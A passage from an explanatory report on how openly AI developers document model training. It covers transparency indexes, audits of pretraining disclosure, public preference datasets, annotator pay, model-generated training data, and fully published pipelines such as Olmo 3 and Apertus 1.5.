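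In at least 30 of the 120 entries on the list, one developer tuned a base model that another had trained, and more than half of those use one of Meta's Llama models. For Tülu, for example, Ai2 published the data and code it used to tune Llama 3.1, but it could not publish Meta's pretraining data.

The best-known open-weight models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, Llama 4, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen, are in the bottom half of the index. For Mistral Large 3, the index's assessors found both sets of weights but no training code, preprint or data sheet. In a statement in Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report*, Mistral writes, "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

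Lumo, a chatbot that the European internet company Proton advertised as open source, ranks last. Dingemanse (2025) found that only the code for its mobile and web apps was public. Proton replied that Lumo is not a model but a service that uses open models, including one of Ai2's. That is a reasonable reply about the models, but Proton had not published the system prompt or the method that chooses which model answers a question, so users could not tell which model they were getting.

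Two other surveys had similar findings. The Open Data Institute assessed how well the developers of 22 models documented their data, and rated five high, six medium and eleven low. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Its introduction also praises a Swiss project for releasing its weights, data and training code, so the 16 evidently do not include the most open models and are better evidence about well-known ones.

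### What developers disclose about pretraining

The most detailed evidence on pretraining comes from *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), an audit of 41 releases from 17 model families, published in October. It scores each release 1 or 0 on 24 questions about pretraining from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Seven questions concern where the data came from, three how the developer processed it, and five its size, make-up and availability. Four cover computing power, and three cover training methods and code. The last two concern which earlier model the release derives from and how far the training data overlaps with the test questions.

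Islam and Zaman classed 27 of the releases as open-weight and 14 as "open source/reproducible", a group that roughly matches this report's fully open models. The open-weight releases averaged 5.19 out of 24, and the fully open ones averaged 16.07. The lowest fully open score was 14, for BLOOM, while the highest open-weight score was 10, for Llama 1 and the first Falcon models. Mistral 7B and Mixtral each scored 1. The highest score in the audit was 18, for Cerebras-GPT.

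| What the developer disclosed | Open-weight (27) | Fully open (14) |
|---|---|---|
| Stages of pretraining | 27 | 14 |
| Amount of data | 23 | 14 |
| All processing methods | 10 | 14 |
| Number and type of processors | 9 | 10 |
| Ways of acquiring the data | 5 | 14 |
| Five largest public sources | 1 | 8 |
| Share of each language | 2 | 0 |
| Share of each domain, such as news or code | 0 | 3 |
| Enough detail to rebuild the data | 0 | 14 |
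| Code for training and running the model | 0 | 14 |
| Computation used in the final run | 0 | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and tests | 0 | 0 |

All 41 reports score zero in the last row because each has at least one headline score with no published figure for the overlap between training data and test questions. To get the point, a developer must report this overlap for every test of ability whose results it publishes. Some developers do check for contamination. Meta searched Llama 3.1's training data for runs of eight tokens that also appeared in test questions and published results for the main benchmarks, but it left some out. Ai2 released its data and a search tool, but Olmo 3 also scored zero.

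Scores on some of the other questions understate what outsiders can find or work out about fully open models. All 14 fully open releases scored zero on whether a named third party has direct access to the training data, although anyone can download much of it. BLOOM also scored zero on the share of documents in each language, even though BigScience published the amount of text in each of its languages. It probably scored zero because the question calls for shares of documents and the method of labelling them.

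### How much of the gap comes from the definitions?

The difference between 5.19 and 16.07 partly reflects how the groups were defined. Islam and Zaman classed a release as fully open if its developer gave substantial access to the training code and to either the data or the information needed to rebuild it. Two of the 24 questions cover those same things. All 14 fully open releases scored on both questions and no open-weight release scored on either, so removing the two questions lowers the fully open average by two points and leaves the open-weight average unchanged.

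Four more questions, which follow less directly from the definitions, cover data from the developer's own users, notice to those users, licensed data and payment for that data. A developer can score by stating that it used no such data, which is easy for developers that list all their sources. A developer that says nothing scores zero. At least 13 of the 14 fully open releases scored on each question, compared with one or two of the 27 open-weight releases.

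| Questions counted | Open-weight average | Fully open average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 5.2 | 16.1 | 10.9 |
| Without training code and rebuildable data | 5.2 | 14.1 | 8.9 |
| Also without the four on user and licensed data | 5.0 | 10.2 | 5.2 |

The other 18 questions account for about half the gap. Most of that half concerns how developers acquired and processed the data, which an open-weight developer could explain without releasing any of the data. It therefore seems a fair measure of how much less open-weight developers choose to explain.

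The audit also probably makes open-weight developers look better than they are, because almost every release had to come with a technical report to be included. ChatGPT made the first pass over the documents, and both researchers then checked every judgement. The second researcher worked from the first one's records, so the audit has no independent measure of how often two people would agree. A few wrong judgements would not matter much to the comparison between groups, because the differences are so large, but a one-point change between two versions of a model could easily be a coding error.

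### What gets lost between one release and the next

Islam and Zaman also compared each release with the next one in the same family. Across 24 comparisons, the score fell 11 times, rose 6 times and stayed the same 7 times. In total, later releases lost 38 points of disclosure and gained 28. Open-weight models accounted for 20 of the 24 comparisons and 10 of the 11 falls. DeepSeek's successive releases, from its first language model to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 6, 6, 6, 5, 4 and 3.

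Meta's Llama family is the clearest example of lost information about sources. For Llama 1, Meta named seven sources and gave the share of each:

- CommonCrawl web pages: 67%
- C4, a filtered set of web pages: 15%
- GitHub: 4.5%
- Wikipedia: 4.5%
- Books: 4.5%
- arXiv papers: 2.5%
- Stack Exchange: 2%

Within months, the company Together and several research groups used the list to build RedPajama, a public imitation of the dataset with about 1.2 trillion tokens. Nobody could have done this for Llama 2, because Meta no longer named its data sources.

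| | Llama 1 | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the data | Seven named sources with shares | "Publicly available sources" | 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code, 8% multilingual |
| Acquisition score, out of 7 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Processing score, out of 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total, out of 24 | 10 | 6 | 8 |

With Llama 3.1, Meta again explained how it filtered and cleaned the text, and the total rose. But its four categories group the text by subject rather than by source. Readers can therefore learn whether Meta trained on books from the Llama 1 report but not from the Llama 3.1 report, although the later report describes processing in more detail.

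Islam and Zaman carried an earlier description forward only if the developer stated that it still applied, so a company could lose a point without deleting anything. In some of the 38 losses, nothing may have changed and the company just did not say so. Islam and Zaman recommend that developers state with each release which older descriptions still hold, which would take very little effort.

Fully open model families also drop some details from one release to the next, though they drop less. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but six answers differed. Ai2 gained points for disclosing its web crawling, the make-up of its data by domain and its hardware. It lost points for omitting the total computation, who owned the computers and which earlier models Olmo 3 was derived from. Outsiders can recover some of the missing facts from the released files, which isn't possible with Llama.

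### What companies disclose

The audit covers only models with downloadable weights, so the best comparison for closed developers is the full Foundation Model Transparency Index. Wan and colleagues found that its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall of 18 points overstates the change in company behaviour. Besides rewriting the questions, the team scored four companies for the first time, and all four did badly. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also records that only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to prepare a report, down from 74% the year before. Some companies did become less open, however. The Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy and carbon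 emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

Releasing weights did not guarantee a good score. IBM and AI21 Labs, which release weights, averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open-weight models are far more widely used, averaged 30. Wan and colleagues put those three in a middle group with Anthropic, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, which averaged 36 overall. The four American companies with closed flagship models must have averaged about 40, so they scored about ten points higher than DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba.

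American companies scored higher than others mainly on questions about how people use their products and how others can hold the companies to account. On basic facts about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, Stanford CRFM gave Google, OpenAI and Amazon no points. The higher scores therefore do not mean that outsiders know more about how Anthropic or Google trains its models than about how DeepSeek does.

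Of the three leading closed developers, Anthropic disclosed the most. It met nearly all the criteria that OpenAI met, plus others. OpenAI was ahead only on rewards for reporting flaws and on its policy for keeping and deleting data. Among the six companies that the team has scored every year, Meta ranked first and OpenAI a close second in 2023, but in 2025 they were at the bottom. No company, open or closed, adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, which is consistent with the zero in the pretraining audit.

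IBM ranked first among companies in the transparency index, but its Granite models ranked about 70th in the European index in August 2026. The indexes may have covered different versions of Granite, but the main reason for the difference is probably that the European ranking depends much more on releasing data and code.

The December 2025 edition appears to be the latest. Wan and colleagues published it in a journal in 2026, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes a decline in transparency in 2025, but neither adds new scores. The scores therefore do not cover disclosure for models released in 2026.

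### Public feedback data

Islam and Zaman left post-training out of their audit, and few of the company index's questions deal with feedback data. Looking at the datasets themselves is a better way to see what is public at this stage.

OpenAssistant, a project led by the German non-profit LAION, released the best-known dataset made by volunteers. More than 13,500 people contributed 161,443 messages in 35 languages and about 461,000 quality ratings. One volunteer wrote a prompt, others wrote competing replies, and others ranked the replies and marked problems such as rudeness or spam. Conversations could branch at every turn, so the data forms trees. Because the data includes both replies and rankings, developers can use it for instruction tuning and to train a reward model. But the volunteers were not typical users. About nine in ten survey respondents were men, and a reward model trained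 on the volunteers' rankings learns their preferences.

NVIDIA paid for its HelpSteer datasets. For the first, from 2023, people rated about 37,000 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Separate ratings let a developer see why people preferred an answer, for example whether they were simply rewarding length. HelpSteer2, from 2024, has about 10,000 prompts with two answers each, and at least three people rated every answer. Its licence permits commercial use.

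UltraFeedback, also from 2023, contains about 64,000 prompts, each answered by four models drawn from a pool of 17. GPT-4, rather than people, scored every answer for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. This produced far more feedback than the first two HelpSteer sets, at a fraction of the cost of human ratings.

Closed developers have released feedback data too, though only from research projects. In 2022 Anthropic published about 170,000 comparisons in which contractors chose the more helpful or less harmful of two answers from its early models. OpenAI also released the summarization comparisons that outsiders used to replicate its work. Neither company has published the comparisons used to train its current chatbots.

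| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | Who judged them | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (2022) | Anthropic's models | Paid contractors | 170,000 comparisons |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | Volunteers | Volunteers | 161,000 messages, 461,000 ratings |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | 17 models | GPT-4 | 64,000 prompts, four answers each |
| HelpSteer (2023) | An NVIDIA model | Paid annotators | 37,000 rated answers |
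| HelpSteer2 (2024) | Mostly models | Paid annotators | 10,000 prompts, two answers each |

Companies hold much larger collections of feedback data. Meta's set for Llama 2 alone was about a hundred times the size of HelpSteer2. Still, a reward model that NVIDIA trained on HelpSteer2 led a public benchmark for reward models in June 2024. Such benchmarks test whether a reward model picks the better of two answers, not whether training on its scores produces a good chatbot. Liesenfeld and colleagues considered the lack of feedback data a major obstacle for small teams, and the public sets have only partly removed it.

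### The people who do the judging

A rating is hard to interpret without knowing who gave it, what the developer told them to look for, and what they were paid. Developers occasionally disclose the instructions but hardly ever the pay. OpenAI, for example, published parts of its guidelines for InstructGPT's contractors.

Companies tend to offer assurances about annotators' pay. In its May 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic wrote that it works only with labour platforms that share its belief in fair and ethical compensation. NVIDIA was slightly more specific about HelpSteer2, for which it hired annotators through Scale AI, which sets pay according to the project, the skills it needs and the local cost of living. Neither company gave an hourly rate, so readers cannot check whether the pay was fair.

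Journalists have supplied some of the missing figures. *Time* magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya who labelled violent and abusive text for OpenAI, through a contractor, took home about two dollars an hour or less. OpenAI used those labels to build a filter for harmful text, so the figure may not apply to preference data, which workers produce by ranking a chatbot's answers.

The first edition of the transparency index, in 2023, found every company opaque about the human labour used to create training data. Wan and colleagues report that several companies scored better in 2024 by stating that they had used no such labour. That is a disclosure, but it leaves open where the answers and judgements came from instead.

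### Answers from other models

The training examples often came from another company's model, a practice Liesenfeld and colleagues had already noticed in 2023. The Self-Instruct dataset came from GPT-3. Researchers built Baize by collecting questions from online forums and having ChatGPT hold conversations with itself about them. Stanford's Alpaca used 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, which cost less than $500 to generate. Hiring people to write that many answers would have cost far more, which largely explains why the method spread.

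Model-written data is easy to publish because it contains no contractors' work and usually little private information. It can also make a release look more open than it is. Anyone can download UltraFeedback and read GPT-4's scores, but those scores reflect what GPT-4 learned from data OpenAI has never released. If GPT-4 scored one answer above another, readers cannot trace that score back to a guideline or a person.

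Liesenfeld and colleagues describe this as living off the human labour stored in the source model, which is a fair account of where the quality comes from. The objection matters little to a company that wants a working assistant, but a researcher studying how human feedback changes a model cannot treat GPT-4's scores as human feedback.

Blankvoort argues that a developer should count as open only if the whole chain of tuning data is public, and notes that many who claim full openness leave out parts of it. The chain can be long. The makers of Skywork-OR1, which ranks 15th in the European index, further trained a model that DeepSeek had made by tuning one of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from DeepSeek-R1. Three companies would have to publish their data to document that chain completely.

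Developers can also fail to carry over a dataset's licence restrictions to the models they train on it. Baize's makers allowed only research use of their data. According to Liesenfeld and colleagues, the developers of the Falcon models nevertheless used the data while advertising Falcon for commercial use. To find the problem, a company that downloaded Falcon would have had to check the tuning data as well as Falcon's own licence.

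### What closed developers publish instead

Closed developers have started to publish detailed descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec in 2024. It sets out, for example, whose instructions a model should follow when the company, an app's developer and a user disagree. In 2023, Anthropic published a set of principles for Claude that it calls a constitution. It replaced this with a much longer one in January 2026.

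These documents partly serve as annotator guidelines. In the method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses a written principle to choose between two answers, and its choices become preference data. Readers of the principles therefore know something about what the training rewarded, but not how many comparisons Anthropic used, how often the model applied a principle badly, or how much other data went into the same stage. A behaviour specification also describes how a chatbot is meant to behave. If the chatbot departs from it, outsiders can see that but can't tell which stage of training caused it.

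The other main document is the system card, a report that a company publishes when it releases a model. Most of it covers tests of the model's abilities and risks, and the part on training is short. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 lists public web pages, data from third parties, work by labelling services and contractors, conversations from users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself. It gives no amounts or shares. Meta disclosed more about the sources of Llama 1, though Anthropic's card covers more kinds of data. Wan and colleagues found that companies often report test results without enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

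The table gives the usual practice at each stage, but every column has exceptions. NVIDIA, for example, publishes much more than most developers of open-weight models.

| Stage | Closed models | Open-weight models | Fully open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | General categories | Amount, sometimes processing methods; rarely sources | The data, or the means to rebuild it |
| Pretraining code and settings | Withheld | Some settings; no complete training code | Code and settings, often with logs |
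| Base model | Withheld | Often released | Released, often with checkpoints |
| Instruction tuning | Broad description | Method described; data usually withheld by large companies | Data and code |
| Preference data | Withheld, apart from older research datasets | Usually withheld | Usually published, if used |
| Annotators' guidelines and pay | Behaviour specifications; general assurances about pay | Rarely disclosed | Guidelines sometimes; pay rarely |
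| Reinforcement learning | Broad description | Algorithm often described; prompts and checking programs usually withheld | Prompts and code, usually with checking programs |
| Final weights | Withheld | Released | Released |
| Evaluation | Results and risk tests in system cards | Results, sometimes with partial overlap checks | Results and code, sometimes with tools for finding overlap |

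## What does a fully published pipeline contain?

Some developers publish enough for outsiders to trace how a chatbot was built, from the web pages in its training data to its final weights. Two of the most complete examples are Olmo 3, from the American non-profit Ai2, and Apertus 1.5, from a group of Swiss public institutions. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 from scratch on English text. The Swiss team made Apertus 1.5 by continuing to train an earlier multilingual model, and tuned the smaller version on a published charter of values.

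### Tülu 3, the forerunner of Olmo 3's post-training

Ai2 developed much of its post-training on another company's base model, Meta's Llama 3.1. Tülu 3, released in November 2024, started from that model and went through instruction tuning, DPO and RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that most successful post-trained models came with little information about their data, code or recipe. Earlier open recipes, including Ai2's own Tülu 2, did well on some chat tests but lagged in mathematics and in following precise instructions. Ai2 released the data and tools for Tülu 3 and described methods that had failed, so that other teams can avoid repeating them.

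Meta kept its pretraining data private, but Ai2 then applied the recipe to OLMo 2, a model it had pretrained itself on public data. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the team also favoured permissively licensed data and extended the RLVR stage. Olmo 3's two main chatbots, Think and Instruct, are trained in the same three stages.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

| Stage | Data | Size | Released besides code and checkpoints |
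|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix: web pages, academic PDFs, program code, mathematics, Wikipedia | 5.9 trillion tokens (5.5 trillion for the 32B model) | The mix, a 9-trillion-token source pool, a small sample, logs |
| Mid-training | Dolmino Mix: mathematics, code, questions and answers, worked reasoning, selected web pages | 100 billion tokens | The mix, a 2-trillion-token pool, a small sample |
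| Long-context training | Longmino Mix: long PDFs and mid-training data | 50 billion tokens (100 billion for the 32B model) | The mix, a 640-billion-token pool |
| Instruction tuning | Dolci SFT | About 2.15 million examples | The examples |
| DPO | Dolci DPO | About 260,000 pairs | The pairs |
| RLVR | Dolci RL | About 170,000 prompts | The prompts |

The post-training sizes are for the 7-billion-weight version that Zhang and colleagues reran. Ai2 made separate Dolci datasets for Think and for Instruct, which answers without first writing out its reasoning.

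A pool is the cleaned text that Ai2 had available, and a mix is what it trained on. The two differ a lot, in ways that no one could work out from a list of sources alone. Ettinger and colleagues sorted the web pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality. To choose the share of each topic, they trained many tiny models with 30 million weights on different mixes, then fitted formulas to predict how well any other mix would do. The chosen mix had a far larger share of science and software than the web does. Within each topic, the best pages could appear up to seven times.

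The PDFs came from Ai2's own crawler, which collected 238 million files. After filtering, 108 million remained. One filtering step used Google's Gemma models to find documents with personal information that nobody had meant to publish, such as bank statements.

For mid-training, Ai2 tested each candidate dataset by training briefly on 5 billion tokens of it mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, then comparing the result with a run on web text alone. The team tested 25 mathematics sources this way in 80 runs. One of the successful sources, TinyMATH, was made by generating 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 training problems in the MATH benchmark. Adding it raised the MATH score by 13 points. The added data was tailored to that benchmark, though it wasn't contamination because the test questions were left out. A closed developer could do the same without outsiders knowing.

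About 58% of the mid-training tokens come from sources that Ai2 labels synthetic. One existing mathematics dataset worked well, but it had been made with Llama models, whose licence added restrictions, so Ai2 rebuilt it with Alibaba's Qwen3. OpenAI's closed models wrote or rewrote at least 7.7 billion of the 100 billion tokens, including passages of worked reasoning and multiple-choice questions based on Reddit threads. Anyone can download that text, but regenerating it would depend on OpenAI keeping those models available.

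For DPO, Ai2 drew on Delta Learning, which pairs a stronger model's answer with a weaker model's and treats the stronger model's answer as preferred. The last stage rewards correct mathematics, working code and following precise instructions. It also covers general chat, where a model judges the answers because a program can't check them.

Ai2 later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 processors and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think in December 2025. Ai2 reports gains of more than 20 points on IFBench, a test of following instructions, and more than 5 on AIME. The extra training only made more passes over the same prompts, so an outsider needs both the dataset and the length of the run to repeat it.

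Even this release is incomplete in places. The published pretraining mixes are reconstructions of what the training runs sampled, although Ai2 says they include every token used.

### Apertus 1.0 and 1.5

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of the Apertus models in September 2025. ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre led the project, which trained models with 8 and 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how Apertus 1.5 continues from those weights.

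| Stage | Training | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 | 15 trillion tokens of text | Data pipelines, code, intermediate checkpoints |
| Continued pretraining | 4 trillion tokens (8B) or 2 trillion (70B) of text, images and audio | Base models, list of datasets with versions and licences |
| Instruction tuning | Ordinary examples, then long ones | Examples, checkpoint |
| RLVR | Problems with checkable answers, some with images | Code, checkpoint |
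| DPO | Pairs built from model-judged answers | Scored answers, pairs, checkpoint |
| Charter training (8B only) | Self-distillation guided by the charter | Charter, code, final 8B weights |

The team added images and audio by turning them into tokens. It extended the vocabulary with 131,072 codes for pieces of images and 4,096 for sounds, so the model could learn from text, images and audio with the same next-token method. The model still outputs only text.

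**Crawler opt-outs.** Website owners can post machine-readable instructions telling crawlers to stay away, usually in a file called robots.txt. Many added these only after AI companies had started collecting text, when Common Crawl already held copies of their pages. The Apertus team applies opt-outs retroactively, removing an objecting site's pages from older crawls too. Ai2's PDF crawler obeyed robots.txt, but the filtering steps that Ettinger and colleagues list for Common Crawl pages don't include a retroactive check.

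A retroactive opt-out still has limits. It covers only the website that opts out, so copies of an article on other sites can stay in the data. It also can't remove what a model has already learned. Apertus 1.5 starts from Apertus 1.0's weights, so an owner who objected after the first training run can only keep pages out of the new data. The project reduces this problem somewhat by removing personal information and by training in a way that discourages word-for-word memorization.

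**Preferences judged by models.** To make the preference data, the team had a pool of models answer prompts and a judge model score the answers against a written rubric. It then used the scores to pair the answers. The team published the rubric, the scored answers and the pairs. It also tested different judges and simpler rubrics. For the 8B model, the pairs contained answers from the model in training, while the 70B model also learned from pairs prepared in advance.

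The Apertus charter sets out the principles that should guide the models' behaviour. The 8B model's training ends with self-distillation, in which a model acts as its own teacher. Typically the teacher gets extra guidance, and the student learns to respond the same way without it. The 70B model skips this stage, so the two models may not have had the same training on values.

The Apertus 8B checkpoints from before and after charter training are both public, so a researcher could isolate the charter's effect by asking both models the same questions and comparing their answers. Anthropic also publishes principles for Claude, but outsiders can't isolate their effect.

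### What each stage gains and loses

Xu and colleagues released these checkpoints so that others could trace the models' scores from stage to stage. This is useful because every stage adjusts the same weights, so a later stage can undo an earlier one's changes. Apertus 1.5 beats its predecessor on nearly every benchmark, but that comparison doesn't show which stage was responsible for the improvement.

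Amazon's *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), for example, documents eight post-training stages: instruction tuning, six rounds of reinforcement learning for particular skills, and a stage called RLHF. For each reinforcement-learning stage, the table shows scores on one or two tests that the stage targeted, before and after the stage and at the end of the pipeline.

| Stage | Test | Before | After | Final model |
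|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPQA (science) | 68.2 | 73.5 | 75.6 |
| Reasoning | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 90.8 | 88.0 | 88.3 |
| Coding | LiveCodeBench v6 | 68.6 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| Instruction following | IFBench | 63.8 | 77.8 | 76.9 |
| General agent | Tau2-Retail (customer service) | 74.0 | 83.8 | 85.3 |
| Coding agent | SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 65.6 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| Search agent | Seal-0 (web research) | 48.6 | 54.0 | 51.4 |
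| RLHF | Arena-Hard v2 (creative writing) | 38.6 | 53.0 | 53.0 |

Most of the gains lasted, but the reasoning stage lowered the mathematics score it was meant to raise, and the model ended up no better at software repairs than before the coding-agent stage. The second loss is small enough to be chance, since SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems and a score near 66% has a sampling error of about 2 points. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 14-point jump on IFBench.

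Chang and colleagues tested the checkpoint from each stage mainly on the skills targeted in that stage and the next. The table therefore can't show whether the model lost its gain in software repairs during the search stage or the RLHF stage. Anyone could run the missing tests with a public checkpoint from every stage.

### An open recipe on a base model with undisclosed data

Rufus-Air is hard to classify under any definition of openness. Amazon's team describes its data, rewards, settings and order of stages in more detail than most developers do. But the model started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open-weight model whose developer, the Chinese company Z.ai, has not published its pretraining data. Tülu 3 also started from a model without public pretraining data, Llama.

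The instruction-tuning data consists of 9 million examples from 17 public datasets, which the team used without generating new answers or hiring annotators. Models including DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and several versions of Qwen had written many of the answers in these datasets. A full history of Rufus-Air would therefore have to cover the training of these models as well as the base model.

The missing pretraining data matters most for detecting contamination. Chang and colleagues compared their training examples with the benchmarks they report and removed 4,187 of them, including 3,321 from a single synthetic dataset that overlapped with one test of command-line skills. They also found dozens of copies or near-copies of problems from the 2024 AIME. These overlaps show how easily test questions get into public data. Nobody outside Z.ai can run the same check on the base model's pretraining text,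 which is far larger.

By the definitions used here, Rufus-Air is a well-documented recipe applied to an open-weight model, but its pipeline as a whole isn't fully open. The recipe is still valuable to a company that wants to post-train a downloaded model. A researcher who wants to know whether reinforcement learning taught the model to reason, or only brought out what it had already memorized, would do better to start from Olmo 3's base model.

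### Instella-MoE, K2-Horizon and Prelude 9B

AMD's Instella-MoE went through six training stages similar to Olmo 3's: pretraining on 7.1 trillion tokens, mid-training on about 100 billion, long-context training, instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues released a checkpoint from each stage, along with the settings and data mixtures. In mid-training, they trained several copies of the model on different mixtures and averaged the weights, so repeating this stage exactly would take more than one run. The last stage also uses several specialized models as teachers.

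The K2 models come from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. *K2-V2* (2025) describes an earlier model as "360-open", the institute's term for fully open. On 3 September 2026, MBZUAI (2026) announced six K2-Horizon models with weights, code, training data and methodology. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026), also listed intermediate checkpoints. But the launch version of one model's download page, *K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B*, said that only the final checkpoint was out and that the data, training code and other checkpoints would follow.

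The announced materials were available by November. *K2-Horizon* lists 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, logs of 58 training runs and 17 code repositories. The announcement was premature, so an assessor who relied on it in September would have given the models too much credit.

One remaining difference from Olmo 3 is that IFM released the data itself only for pretraining, including about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. For mid-training and post-training, it points to programs that can generate the data again. These programs are useful to anyone who wants to make similar data for another subject, but they are less suited to an exact rerun. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a second batch of examples would differ from the first.

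OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, released Prelude 9B in early December 2026. Its announcement, *Prelude 9B*, lists "the training data" among the released files, but a footnote says that the data for the final phase is "still being packed". KIberblick's *Prelude 9B* (2026) also says in its introduction that the model comes with its training data, then adds in the body of the article that data from the last phase is still in preparation.

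That phase covered about 2 trillion of the model's 10 trillion tokens, according to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026), so as of early December outsiders had the data for roughly the first four fifths of training. They also had checkpoints from before and after the final phase, so they could measure its effect but not trace it to particular documents. Prelude has no post-training to publish yet, but the consortium plans to release a chatbot version within weeks.

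### Who pays, and how much

| Project | Main backer | Reported computing resources |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (32B) | Ai2, a non-profit | 1,024 NVIDIA H100 processors for about 56 days |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss public institutions | The Alps public supercomputer |
| Instella-MoE | AMD | AMD's own MI300X and MI325X processors |
| K2-Horizon | MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi | About 13 days for the largest model's post-training alone |
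| Prelude 9B | OpenEuroLLM, co-funded by the EU | 1,024 processors on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy |
| Rufus-Air | Amazon | 512 NVIDIA H200 processors for instruction tuning |

Ai2's estimate of $2.75 million assumes that it paid for all 1,024 processors for all 56 days, although pretraining used only half of them for the first nine and a half days. The longer run behind Olmo 3.1 took about 113,000 processor-hours, which adds roughly $226,000, or 8%, at the same price of $2 per processor-hour.

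Apertus 1.5 appears to have needed less computing time because it reused an existing model. Xu and colleagues report a speed of 5,474 tokens per second per processor in the first stage with images and audio. At that speed throughout, training the 8B model on its 4 trillion new tokens would have taken about 200,000 processor-hours. This estimate excludes the 70B model, post-training and the 15 trillion tokens used to train each Apertus 1.0 model.

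Chang and colleagues argue that training Rufus-Air takes little enough computing for teams outside the leading laboratories to manage. This is more plausible for the reinforcement-learning stages, which used 8 to 32 machines, than for instruction tuning, which used 64 machines with 512 processors in total. Few universities could reserve that many.

The backers have different reasons for funding this work. AMD sells processors, and a good model trained entirely on them helps advertise them. Reuters described K2-Horizon as part of the United Arab Emirates' effort to become a global centre for AI. Ai2 says it exists to spread the benefits of AI, not to make a profit. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA announced $152 million for an Ai2-led project to build open models for science. OpenEuroLLM relies on EU grants and allotted time on public supercomputers. In March, OpenEuroLLM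 (2026) reported that it had secured time on four of them but would need more. Fully open projects can therefore depend on a few sponsors, and publishing one pipeline does not guarantee funding for the next.

### How much of the feedback is human?

In the five pipelines that have reached this stage, models and programs supply most of the feedback.

| Pipeline | Where the feedback comes from |
|---|---|
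| Olmo 3 | Pairs of answers from stronger and weaker models; checking programs; a model as judge for chat |
| Apertus 1.5 | Scores from a judge model; checkable answers; the charter |
| Instella-MoE | Delta Learning pairs; rewards for following instructions; teacher models |
| K2-Horizon | Automatic checks of results in simulated environments; for two smaller models, pairs made from their own repetitive output |
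| Rufus-Air | Checking programs; model judges |

Some developers still describe training in terms of human feedback or preferences when a model does the judging. Amazon calls its last stage RLHF, although the reward comes from a judge and the team commissioned no new human annotation. *Instella* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the DPO stage of an earlier AMD model as alignment with "human preferences", but the data was Ai2's preference set for OLMo 2, in which a model had judged the answers.

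"Preference tuning" is a more accurate name for this kind of training than "human feedback", which is best kept for data in which people judged the answers. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt. With Delta Learning, nobody compares the two answers in a pair, and the method assumes that the stronger model did better. "Human feedback" isn't entirely wrong, because people still influence the training indirectly. They wrote the Apertus charter, the rubrics and the checking programs, and many of the judge models had learned from human comparisons.

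If a model is the judge and its weights and rubric are public, another team can run it on the same answers and get nearly the same scores. Human judgments are harder to reproduce. Even OpenAI's trained contractors often disagreed with one another, and no outsider can hire the same people again. But if one model does all the judging, its bias, such as scoring long answers too highly, can affect the whole dataset without any disagreement to reveal it.

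Amazon's team ordered its stages with a related risk in mind. It generally put the rewards that a model could most easily exploit towards the end, to limit how long the model trained on them, and RLHF came last.

Because the scored answers for Apertus 1.5 are public, another group could test how the switch to model judges affected the chatbot. They could ask people to compare a sample of the answers, build new pairs from those choices, repeat the DPO stage and compare the resulting chatbot with the original.

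## How do open and closed models compare on performance?

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best publicly available closed models, and fully open models are further behind. The two gaps need separate explanations. Moonshot AI keeps its training data private, as OpenAI does, so publishing data can't explain why its open-weight models lag. Fully open developers do publish their data, but most of them also have far less money than their competitors, and it is hard to tell whether publishing data or having less money matters more.

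### From BLOOM to DeepSeek

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), a Stanford study known as HELM, was one of the first large comparisons of open and closed models under common conditions. It covered 30 models. In English, BLOOM was about as accurate as the original GPT-3 from 2020, but less accurate than Meta's downloadable OPT and newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. BLOOM was as large as GPT-3, but its training was divided among 46 languages, and it was compared with models that OpenAI had already tuned to follow instructions.

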